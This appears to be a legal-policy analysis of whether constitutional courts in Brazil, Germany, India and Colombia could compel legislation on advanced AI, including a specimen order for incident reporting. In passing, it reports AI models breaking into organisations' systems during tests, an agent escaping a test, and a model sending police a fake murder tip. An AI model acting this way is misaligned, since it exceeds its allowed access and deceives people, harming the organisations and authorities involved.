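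Even if the court found a clear gap in the law, Germany's parliament might have no power to fill it. The EU's AI Act generally prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on the development and sale of AI. Since 1986, the Federal Constitutional Court has declined to review EU legislation against German basic rights, as long as the EU's own protection of those rights is essentially equivalent. It would not rewrite the Act or order the Bundestag to contradict it.

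Germany still controls other subjects, including national security, defence, emergency planning and much of the protection of hospitals and power grids. Complainants could argue that parliament has not prepared any of these for attacks by AI agents. They would have to address every existing rule, including the cybersecurity law that Germany tightened in December 2025. The complainants in the software case failed to address the existing rules. Complainants could also ask the court to make the government press for a stricter AI Act, since the climate order requires Germany to seek international solutions. Judges leave governments a lot of freedom in negotiations, so the court would probably mention this briefly in its reasons without ordering anything.

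### Suing the EU for failing to act

EU law has its own remedy for omissions, in article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It works in four steps:

1. The claimant formally calls on an EU institution, such as the Commission, to act.
2. The institution has two months to define its position.
3. If it does not, the claimant has another two months to go to court.
4. If the judges find an unlawful failure, the institution must take the measures needed to comply with the judgment.

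Germany or the European Parliament could bring such an action fairly easily, but an ordinary resident almost certainly could not. Private claimants must show that the institution failed to adopt an act that would have concerned them directly and individually.

The duty must also be precise. In 1985 the Court of Justice held that the Council, where national ministers meet, had unlawfully failed to open up international transport services by the date the treaty set. The court rejected the wider complaint that there was no common transport policy, because the treaty did not define clearly enough what the Council had to do. A complaint that the EU does too little to protect people against advanced AI is much more like the complaint the court rejected.

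A better target for a lawsuit would be a specific task with a legal deadline. An EU regulation required the European Commission to set criteria by December 2013 for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court ruled against the Commission in December 2015. The Commission had argued that it first needed to study the economic effects, but the court held that this did not excuse the delay. The Commission adopted the criteria for biocides in September 2017, almost four years late.

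The Commission can also end most such cases by defining its position, even if its answer is no. A court would be unlikely to find inaction on the summer's incidents, because the AI Office has already sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, after finding that the documents they had supplied voluntarily were insufficient. In early December it was still assessing their replies, and Stanciuc reports that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

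### Developers based abroad

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and none of the four countries can directly supervise a laboratory in San Francisco. A defendant state would argue that this makes a national law useless. The German climate order largely answers that argument, because the court held that the state must act even though it cannot solve the problem alone. A claimant should still be able to say what a national law would achieve.

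A national law can require a foreign developer that sells access to its model in the country to appoint a local representative, disclose test results and report incidents. It can also bind local data centres, companies that build products on the model, and government buyers. Brazil has shown that this can work against a reluctant foreign company. An STF justice blocked the social network X in August 2024 after it failed to name a legal representative, and X named one and was back online by early October.

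Such a law has less effect on what developers do before release. One of the July break-ins involved an internal research model that nobody could buy. A country could make access to its market depend on how a company tests all its models, but the company might leave instead. That risk is greater for Colombia than for India or the EU because its market is smaller. Models whose weights anyone can download are even harder to regulate because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall them once they are released.

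The danger crosses borders too. An AI agent that escaped from a test in California could break into a hospital's computer systems in Bogotá even if the model was not sold in Colombia. A national law can mainly make those systems more secure and ensure that someone tells the hospital what happened.

### How long the case would take

The automation case gives a fairly good idea of the timetable in Brazil.

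| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information to the oral arguments | 21 September 2022 to 22 August 2024 | 23 months |
| Oral arguments to the ruling | 22 August 2024 to 9 October 2025 | 13½ months |
| Time for Congress to pass a law | 9 October 2025 to 9 October 2027 | 24 months |
| Total | | 60½ months, or about five years |

AI can change a great deal within the court's five-year timetable. In May 2025 Chollet and colleagues introduced a test of abstract visual puzzles in *ARC-AGI-2* and reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% on it. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). That rise took 18 months, less than a third of the time the court would allow.

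If a party had filed an action over advanced AI in May 2025, the STF, on the same timetable, would hear oral arguments in April 2027, rule in June 2028 and expect a law by June 2030. The score on the puzzles would have passed 95% five months before the hearing, but the claimant's original evidence would describe models that could solve almost none of them.

The comparison shows that a court should not put technical details into an order that takes effect years later. However, puzzle scores don't measure how dangerous a system is, and nobody can project the trend forward because a score of 95.8% has almost no room left to rise.

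A claimant could save some time by asking for urgent measures, which Brazil's STF can grant in omission cases. In Colombia, judges must decide a tutela within ten days at first instance. But the claimant would have to prove a complicated danger quickly, and appeals can still take years, as they did in the CoronApp case. Most of the delay in Brazil came before the ruling, so a shorter deadline for Congress would remove less than half of it.

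### A specimen order

If the STF accepted the claim, it could plausibly make an order like this:

1. Congress has failed to protect life and security adequately against severe harm from the most capable AI models. It has 12 months to pass a law.
2. The law must make developers who offer such models in Brazil check their test records for serious incidents and report any they find within three days, including incidents during tests abroad.
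3. The national data protection authority receives the reports until Congress chooses a regulator.
4. The regulator reports to Congress every year on what it has learned and whether the rules are still adequate.
5. If Congress misses the deadline, the reporting duty and the yearly reviews apply as an interim rule until it passes a law.

A 12-month deadline is shorter than the STF's usual 18 months, but the justices have used it in two tax cases, and the Chamber already has an AI bill. Congress missed both of those deadlines, so a short deadline would mainly bring the interim rule into force earlier.

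The evidence supports the reporting duty. Anthropic identified the July break-ins on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July, which suggests that notice within three days is feasible. Philadelphia's police, by contrast, learned on 7 October about a tip from 18 July. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to tell them. The duty includes checking records because the January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. It has to cover tests because all four break-ins happened during them.

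A named regulator matters because someone must be able to demand more than a company offers, as the AI Office did in October. The STF could use an existing body, as it did with the federal auditors in the tax compensation case. The data protection authority is the natural candidate, since the Senate's AI bill gives it the coordinating role. It may have few people who can assess an advanced model, so at first it might do little more than collect reports and pass on warnings.

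Yearly reviews would be far more frequent than Germany's reviews of its aircraft noise limits. But a regulator would have something new to examine each year, because Anthropic already publishes reports on its risks every three to six months.

The order includes an interim rule because Brazilian deadlines with a fallback have led to laws more often than deadlines without one. Judges can also write a reporting rule without inventing much, because Brazil's data protection law already requires companies to report security incidents, generally within three working days under the data protection authority's regulations. The STF could extend that model to AI incidents, as it extended the strike law.

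The order leaves out fines, because the STF would face the same objection as in the homophobia case if it created a punishment without a statute. The order could let victims claim damages from developers who hide an incident. It does not limit what models may do or halt their use, because judges could not yet tell from the evidence where to set a limit.

Courts in the other three countries would have to issue a shorter order. German judges could not impose the reporting duty, because the AI Act already contains one and the Commission enforces it, but they could require yearly reviews of how prepared German hospitals and power grids are. India's Supreme Court might ask CERT-In to consider a reporting rule and respond by a set date, which would be more than Goswami obtained. Colombia's Constitutional Court could tell public bodies to buy AI only from developers who agree to report incidents,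 much as its CoronApp ruling led to standards for the state's own systems.

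## Whether courts should compel AI regulation

A court can have the power to order a law on advanced AI and still be wrong to use that power. Scholars have argued for decades about whether judges should overrule legislatures, but most had in mind judges who strike down statutes. Some of their arguments are weaker against judges who order a legislature to pass a statute.

### Democratic authority

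The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, gives two reasons why judges should not have the final say over legislation. He sees no reason to think that courts protect rights better than elected legislatures, because lawyers get distracted by precedents and the wording of texts. He also thinks the practice is illegitimate, because a majority vote among a few unelected judges overrides everyone else's. He points to Britain in the 1960s, where Parliament debated and settled the law on abortion, homosexuality and the death penalty.

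Waldron's argument applies only to societies where democratic institutions are in good working order and most citizens take rights seriously. He objects to what he calls strong judicial review, in which courts can refuse to apply a statute or strike it down, but he accepts that courts may hold officials to the law.

In *Responsive Constitutionalism and Review in the Spanish-speaking world*, the constitutional lawyer Rosalind Dixon (2026) answers that even a healthy legislature can fail in two ways. It has a blind spot when it overlooks how a law affects some people or never hears from them. A burden of inertia arises when many voters want a problem addressed but nothing happens, because legislators are busy, the subject would split a governing coalition, or officials are slow and nobody supervises them. Dixon wants judges to counter these failures with orders that legislators can still respond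 to. In an earlier reply to Waldron, she argued that people who accept his case should still treat this weaker kind of review differently from the strong kind.

Waldron's objection mostly doesn't apply to a deadline order, which overrides no statute and lets the legislature decide what the law will say. It applies more strongly to a court-made interim rule, which people must obey even though no elected body passed it. But an ordinary majority can usually replace that rule, whereas reversing a decision that strikes down a statute may take a constitutional amendment.

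One weakness of the argument from inertia is that it assumes the public wants something done. Verdugo and López (2026), in *Uphill Responsive Constitutionalism*, separate three things people might agree on: that a problem exists, that the current policy is wrong, and what should replace it. Chileans agreed for years that their pension and health systems had serious problems, but not on whether the market or the state should fix them. Judges intervened repeatedly, but Congress did not reform pensions until 2025, and the health reform has still not come. Verdugo and López think the pension reform happened despite the judges. They conclude that courts can make a problem more visible but can rarely help people agree on a solution. Dixon is more hopeful, and thinks a court can prompt better debate when people agree that a problem exists and that current policy is wrong, even if they disagree on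 what should replace it, as long as the court's reasoning leaves the options open.

On this test, an order on advanced AI would be easier to defend in Brazil than in India. Brazil's Senate has passed a general AI bill, so at least one chamber agrees on the outline of a solution. India's government denies that current policy is wrong, because it thinks existing statutes are enough.

Fallon (2008) argues in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review* that courts and legislatures should both be able to veto laws that might violate fundamental rights, because wrongly blocking a law usually does less harm than wrongly allowing a violation. His argument does not assume that courts understand rights better than legislatures do. However, it does not apply well to orders to legislate. A veto protects people from the state, but a new AI law would restrict developers and users, so an unnecessary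 order could harm their rights.

### Problems with many interacting parts

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, doubted that courts could handle problems he called polycentric, in which every choice affects all the others. He thought such problems were poorly suited to a process in which each side presents evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in its favour. One of his examples was a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums in equal shares. How much a museum wants one painting depends on which others it gets, so a judge cannot allocate the paintings one by one.

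Much of AI regulation affects people outside the court case. A strict duty to test models before release might favour large developers, who can afford it. Smaller companies might then switch to models whose weights anyone can download, which are harder to control. In a case between a claimant and the government, the judge may never hear from those companies.

An order that lets the legislature decide the content of the law avoids part of this problem. In the automation case, for example, the STF let Congress choose how to protect workers.

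But the legislature's time is also limited. A judge who orders it to deal with AI first delays other work, after hearing mainly from people who care about AI. Verdugo and López point out that voters can agree a problem is real and still want others dealt with first. The court may also have to rule on the new law's content later, if someone complains that it is too weak. The judges will have little to measure the law against if the first order said little about what it should contain.

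Fuller accepted that almost every case has some polycentric element, so the practical question is how much a court can manage. A duty to report serious incidents has relatively few effects on other rules, while a licensing system for advanced models would affect prices, competition, research and trade. Fuller's argument is therefore a good reason for judges not to design a licensing system, but a much weaker reason not to issue an order limited to reporting.

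### Whether rulings change anything

In *The Hollow Hope*, the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argues that American courts rarely produce social change by themselves. Dixon (2024), in *Dynamic, Regressive, or Obstructionist Courts*, sets out Rosenberg's reasons. Constitutional rights cover only some of what reformers want, judges are not fully independent of the other branches, and courts lack the tools to design policies and carry them out. One of Rosenberg's main examples is *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that recognised a right to abortion. The number of legal abortions had been rising for two or three years before the ruling, and the trend continued after it.

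Rosenberg thinks officials are likely to carry out a ruling if at least one of four conditions holds:

1. Someone outside the court rewards compliance.
2. Someone outside the court makes non-compliance costly.
3. The market can carry out the ruling.
4. Officials who are already willing to act can use the ruling as cover.

Rodríguez-Garavito answers that such tests miss a ruling's indirect effects. Besides policy and living conditions, Rodríguez-Franco and Rodríguez-Garavito consider whether a ruling brings new people into the decisions and changes how the public sees the problem. In Colombia, officials began to treat displacement as a violation of rights.

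The indirect effects of court rulings are hard to measure. Rosenberg found only limited evidence that famous rulings had increased media and public attention. Dixon replies that this finding may miss effects on social media, and that a ruling can give a movement something to organise around.

More recent research suggests that the indirect effects appear when there is sustained monitoring and an active civil society. Both were missing in two cases where rulings had little result, which are part of a comparison by the political scientist Sandra Botero described in Review of Democracy's *When Do Courts Matter* (2025). One case concerned the health and survival of Indigenous communities in the Argentine province of Chaco, and the other concerned environmental damage in the Colombian city of Cúcuta.

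Rosenberg and his critics both think a ruling needs allies, so they disagree less than they seem to. For advanced AI, the last of his conditions is probably the most promising. A ministry or data protection authority that wants reporting rules but faces opposition from industry could tell its critics that the court left it no choice. The market could help a little too, if hospitals and banks refused to buy from developers that hide incidents. Ordinary people could help less than in the food case, because parents could see whether a school served lunch, but nobody outside an AI company can easily see whether its tests have become safer.

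### People who are not yet born

Future people cannot vote, even though a catastrophe could prevent them from ever being born. *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (Araujo and Koessler 2021) examines all national written constitutions, past and present, and describes future generations as a new holder of legal interests. A 2022 Verfassungsblog article with the same title reports that 81 of 196 constitutions mentioned future generations by 2021. The trend began in the early 1990s, about two decades after constitutions began to protect the environment.

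The environmental clauses in the Brazilian and German constitutions mention future generations but not technology in general. *The Protection of Future Generations in Digital Constitutionalism* (2025) extends this protection to digital matters, drawing on the German climate order and a 2025 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. Both concern the climate, so a court would have to reason by analogy to apply them to AI.

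Some lawyers think judges should protect future people as they protect a minority that the majority can always outvote. But nobody can ask future people what they want. A claimant could argue that future people need strict limits on AI, and a developer could answer that they need the medicines AI might discover. A judge who relied only on the interests of future people could justify either policy.

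Nolan argues in *Children and Future Generations Rights before the Courts* that unclear definitions have already hampered environmental cases of this kind. *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"* recommends that lawyers stop giving rights to people who do not exist and rely instead on the duties that constitutions already place on the state.

The German climate order largely followed that approach, because it tied the claim to the freedom of living complainants and to a target that parliament had chosen. *The Future Rights of Present Generations*, published in 2023 on the blog of an international association of constitutional lawyers (IACL-AIDC), suggests a similar change of focus. That focus suits advanced AI well, because many of the dangers people fear could arrive within the lifetime of today's children. A claimant who can show a serious risk to everyone now alive has little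 need to invoke future people in court, even though they may matter enormously in ethics.

### Whether human rights law requires AI regulation

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have an international duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument has three steps:

1. The precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law, says that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. They consider it a general principle of international law.
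2. The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, even if a private company or a natural disaster causes them and even if the threat is not imminent.
3. States must therefore keep assessing the risk from AI and pass laws on how developers license, operate, secure and supervise their systems.

The second step has good support. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to waste sites, reservoirs and natural disasters. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, also says that a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. Druzin and colleagues cite the committee's decision on a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which it considered threats from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. But the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still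 had time to protect the islands, and a government could argue that it also still has time to protect people from AI.

The first step is weaker. Many of the rulings that Druzin and colleagues cite allow a state to act on uncertain evidence but do not require it to. In a dispute over asbestos, for example, the World Trade Organization's appeal body said that a government may rely on a respected minority of scientists. That would help a country defend an AI law against a trade complaint, but not help a claimant force the country to pass one. The committee's endorsement of precaution concerns the environment, climate change and unsustainable development. Druzin and colleagues also favour making developers prove that their systems are safe, though they concede that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks enough international support.

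Even a clear international duty would not settle what a national court can order. India's Supreme Court rejected a treaty-based demand for a law against torture. In Brazil and Colombia, human rights treaties rank above ordinary statutes, so judges there could more easily use an international duty to interpret the right to life.

The critics whom Druzin and colleagues answer oppose this kind of law altogether. The American law professor John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain while experts disagree about whether it threatens humanity's existence, so governments should wait until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, of a think tank that favours innovation, warn that precaution will slow adoption and reduce countries' growth and competitiveness.

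Waiting makes sense if a mistake can be corrected later, but Druzin and colleagues doubt that it can. They point out that Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts "a large margin of safety" for catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can calculate. Sunstein also wants governments to choose the cheapest way of achieving that margin, however.

McGinnis's argument is much stronger against detailed controls than against a duty to report. A government that waits to learn more needs someone to collect the information, and developers currently decide most of what outsiders find out. People much more worried about AI than McGinnis could support a reporting duty for the same reason.

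### Laws written under pressure

When a court sets a deadline for legislation, whoever already has a draft law has an advantage. For AI, that may well be the developers, who know the technology best and can afford good lawyers. Germany's Genetic Engineering Act, passed within months of the Kassel ruling, suited the industry fairly well.

Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, quotes Stephen Gardbaum's view that courts should help counter "capture of the political process by special interests". Lobbying may be why no law exists, but it may also shape the law that a court order produces. Judges can limit that influence by setting minimum requirements for the law, such as making developers report incidents during testing as well as after release, though each requirement takes a choice away from the legislature.

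Dixon describes how an open-ended ruling can go wrong. In 2021 Ecuador's Constitutional Court ruled on access to abortion after rape and left legislators much of the choice about how to change the law. Congress passed a law largely in line with the ruling, but the president vetoed it and proposed a far more restrictive version, with about 60 hurdles to a legal abortion. The court has since suspended 13 of them. Dixon thinks an open-ended order can still be the right start if judges are willing to reject a bad response. A claimant who wins an order on AI should therefore expect to go back to court.

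A hurried law can also become outdated. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computing, so the Act lets the European Commission change the figure. A national law without such a clause could keep regulating older models while missing newer ones. Dixon describes a related problem, reverse inertia, in which a court's ruling becomes hard to change even though it no longer matches what most people want. An expiry date of the kind Justice Gilmar Mendes suggested would help, though a divided Congress might let the law lapse without replacing it.

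If judges reliably fill gaps in the law, legislators may also stop trying to fill them. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet calls this democratic debilitation. It is a particular risk with AI, because new gaps will keep appearing and many legislators would be glad to leave them to somebody else.

### International competition and retaliation

The worry about losing an AI race applies mainly to the United States and China. None of the four countries in this reference is home to a leading developer of advanced AI, so the main risk of a strict law is that they would lose access to products. Companies have delayed some AI products in the EU and cited its rules as the reason. But the risk depends on what the law requires, and a developer is unlikely to leave India or Germany because it has to report break-ins.

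Responsibility for harm that crosses borders also falls mainly on the country where the harm starts. Druzin and colleagues cite the Inter-American Court of Human Rights for this rule. If their argument is right, the United States has the heaviest duty, and a court in Bogotá or Brasília can do little to enforce it.

Foreign governments can also put pressure on judges. In July 2025 the US government announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods. Its main complaint was the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, but it also objected to the STF's orders against American social media companies. That month it also imposed financial sanctions on Justice Alexandre de Moraes, which it lifted in December. A court order aimed at American AI companies could provoke a similar response.

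Domestic pressure can do more lasting harm. Brazil's Senate voted in November 2023 for a constitutional amendment to stop individual justices from suspending laws on their own. Verdugo and López warn that people who no longer see a court as impartial may disobey it, try to capture it or change the constitution to weaken it. Dixon worries that a court damaged this way will be less able to protect elections and the rule of law later. Dixon and Yap add that courts can correct failures of democracy only if they are independent, have political support and get the timing right.

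This is a good reason for a court to avoid a sweeping order when the legal basis is weak, but it does not justify ignoring a clear duty. If it did, anyone powerful enough to threaten the judges could avoid complying with the constitution. A narrow order with an obvious legal basis is also easier to defend in public.

### Telling restraint from neglect

A legislature may decide that having no AI law is better than having a bad one. Whether that is a defence in court depends on what the constitution requires. If it expressly demands a law, as Brazil's does on automation, even a carefully reasoned refusal to pass one is a breach. If it imposes only a general duty to protect life, the legislature may reasonably conclude that existing laws are enough, and judges should normally respect that conclusion.

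They cannot respect a decision that nobody made, however. A court could ask four questions to find out whether anybody made one:

1. Did someone with authority decide, for example by a vote, a veto or a published policy?
2. Did that person or body consider the danger the claimant is worried about?
3. Did they give reasons that outsiders can check?
4. Did they look at the question again when the facts changed?

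German judges already ask something like the second and third questions when they check whether parliament assessed a situation in a justifiable way. The fourth is similar to asking whether parliament has met its duty to monitor and improve its laws. A judge can answer all of these questions without deciding how dangerous AI is.

California offers an example of genuine restraint. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a safety bill for the most powerful AI models, saying that it targeted models by their size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings. A year later he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. One can disagree with the veto, but the governor made a decision, explained it and later returned to the subject.

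| Case | Was there a decision? | Were there reasons? | Did they return to it? | Restraint or neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety bill, California | Yes, a veto | Yes | Yes, within a year | Restraint |
| General AI law, India | Yes, by the government | Yes, existing statutes are enough | Too early to tell | Restraint so far |
| Law against torture, India | No, only "active consideration" | Only for the delay | Repeatedly, without deciding | Neglect |
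| Same-sex marriage, Colombia | Yes, the Senate voted no | Yes, in debate | The court settled it | A deliberate refusal |
| Automation, Brazil | No final vote on a general law | Only that bills were pending | Repeatedly, without deciding | Neglect |

India's position on AI could become harder to defend. The government adopted it before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins by their models. If the government never considers those incidents, a decision that was reasonable in 2025 will gradually become neglect. Parliament also never voted on the position, which weakens any argument that judges must defer to elected legislators.

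If a court finds that a legislature has neglected a general duty, the most fitting order would require it to decide within a fixed time whether to legislate, and to publish its reasons either way. Waldron's supporters should find this easier to accept than an order to pass a law, because legislators could still decide against one.

Governments could abuse the test by commissioning a cursory report and calling it a decision. Judges would then have to assess whether the government had seriously examined the danger, which would raise some of the technical questions they wanted to avoid. But even a cursory report would give critics specific claims to check and challenge, which they would mostly lack if the government said nothing.
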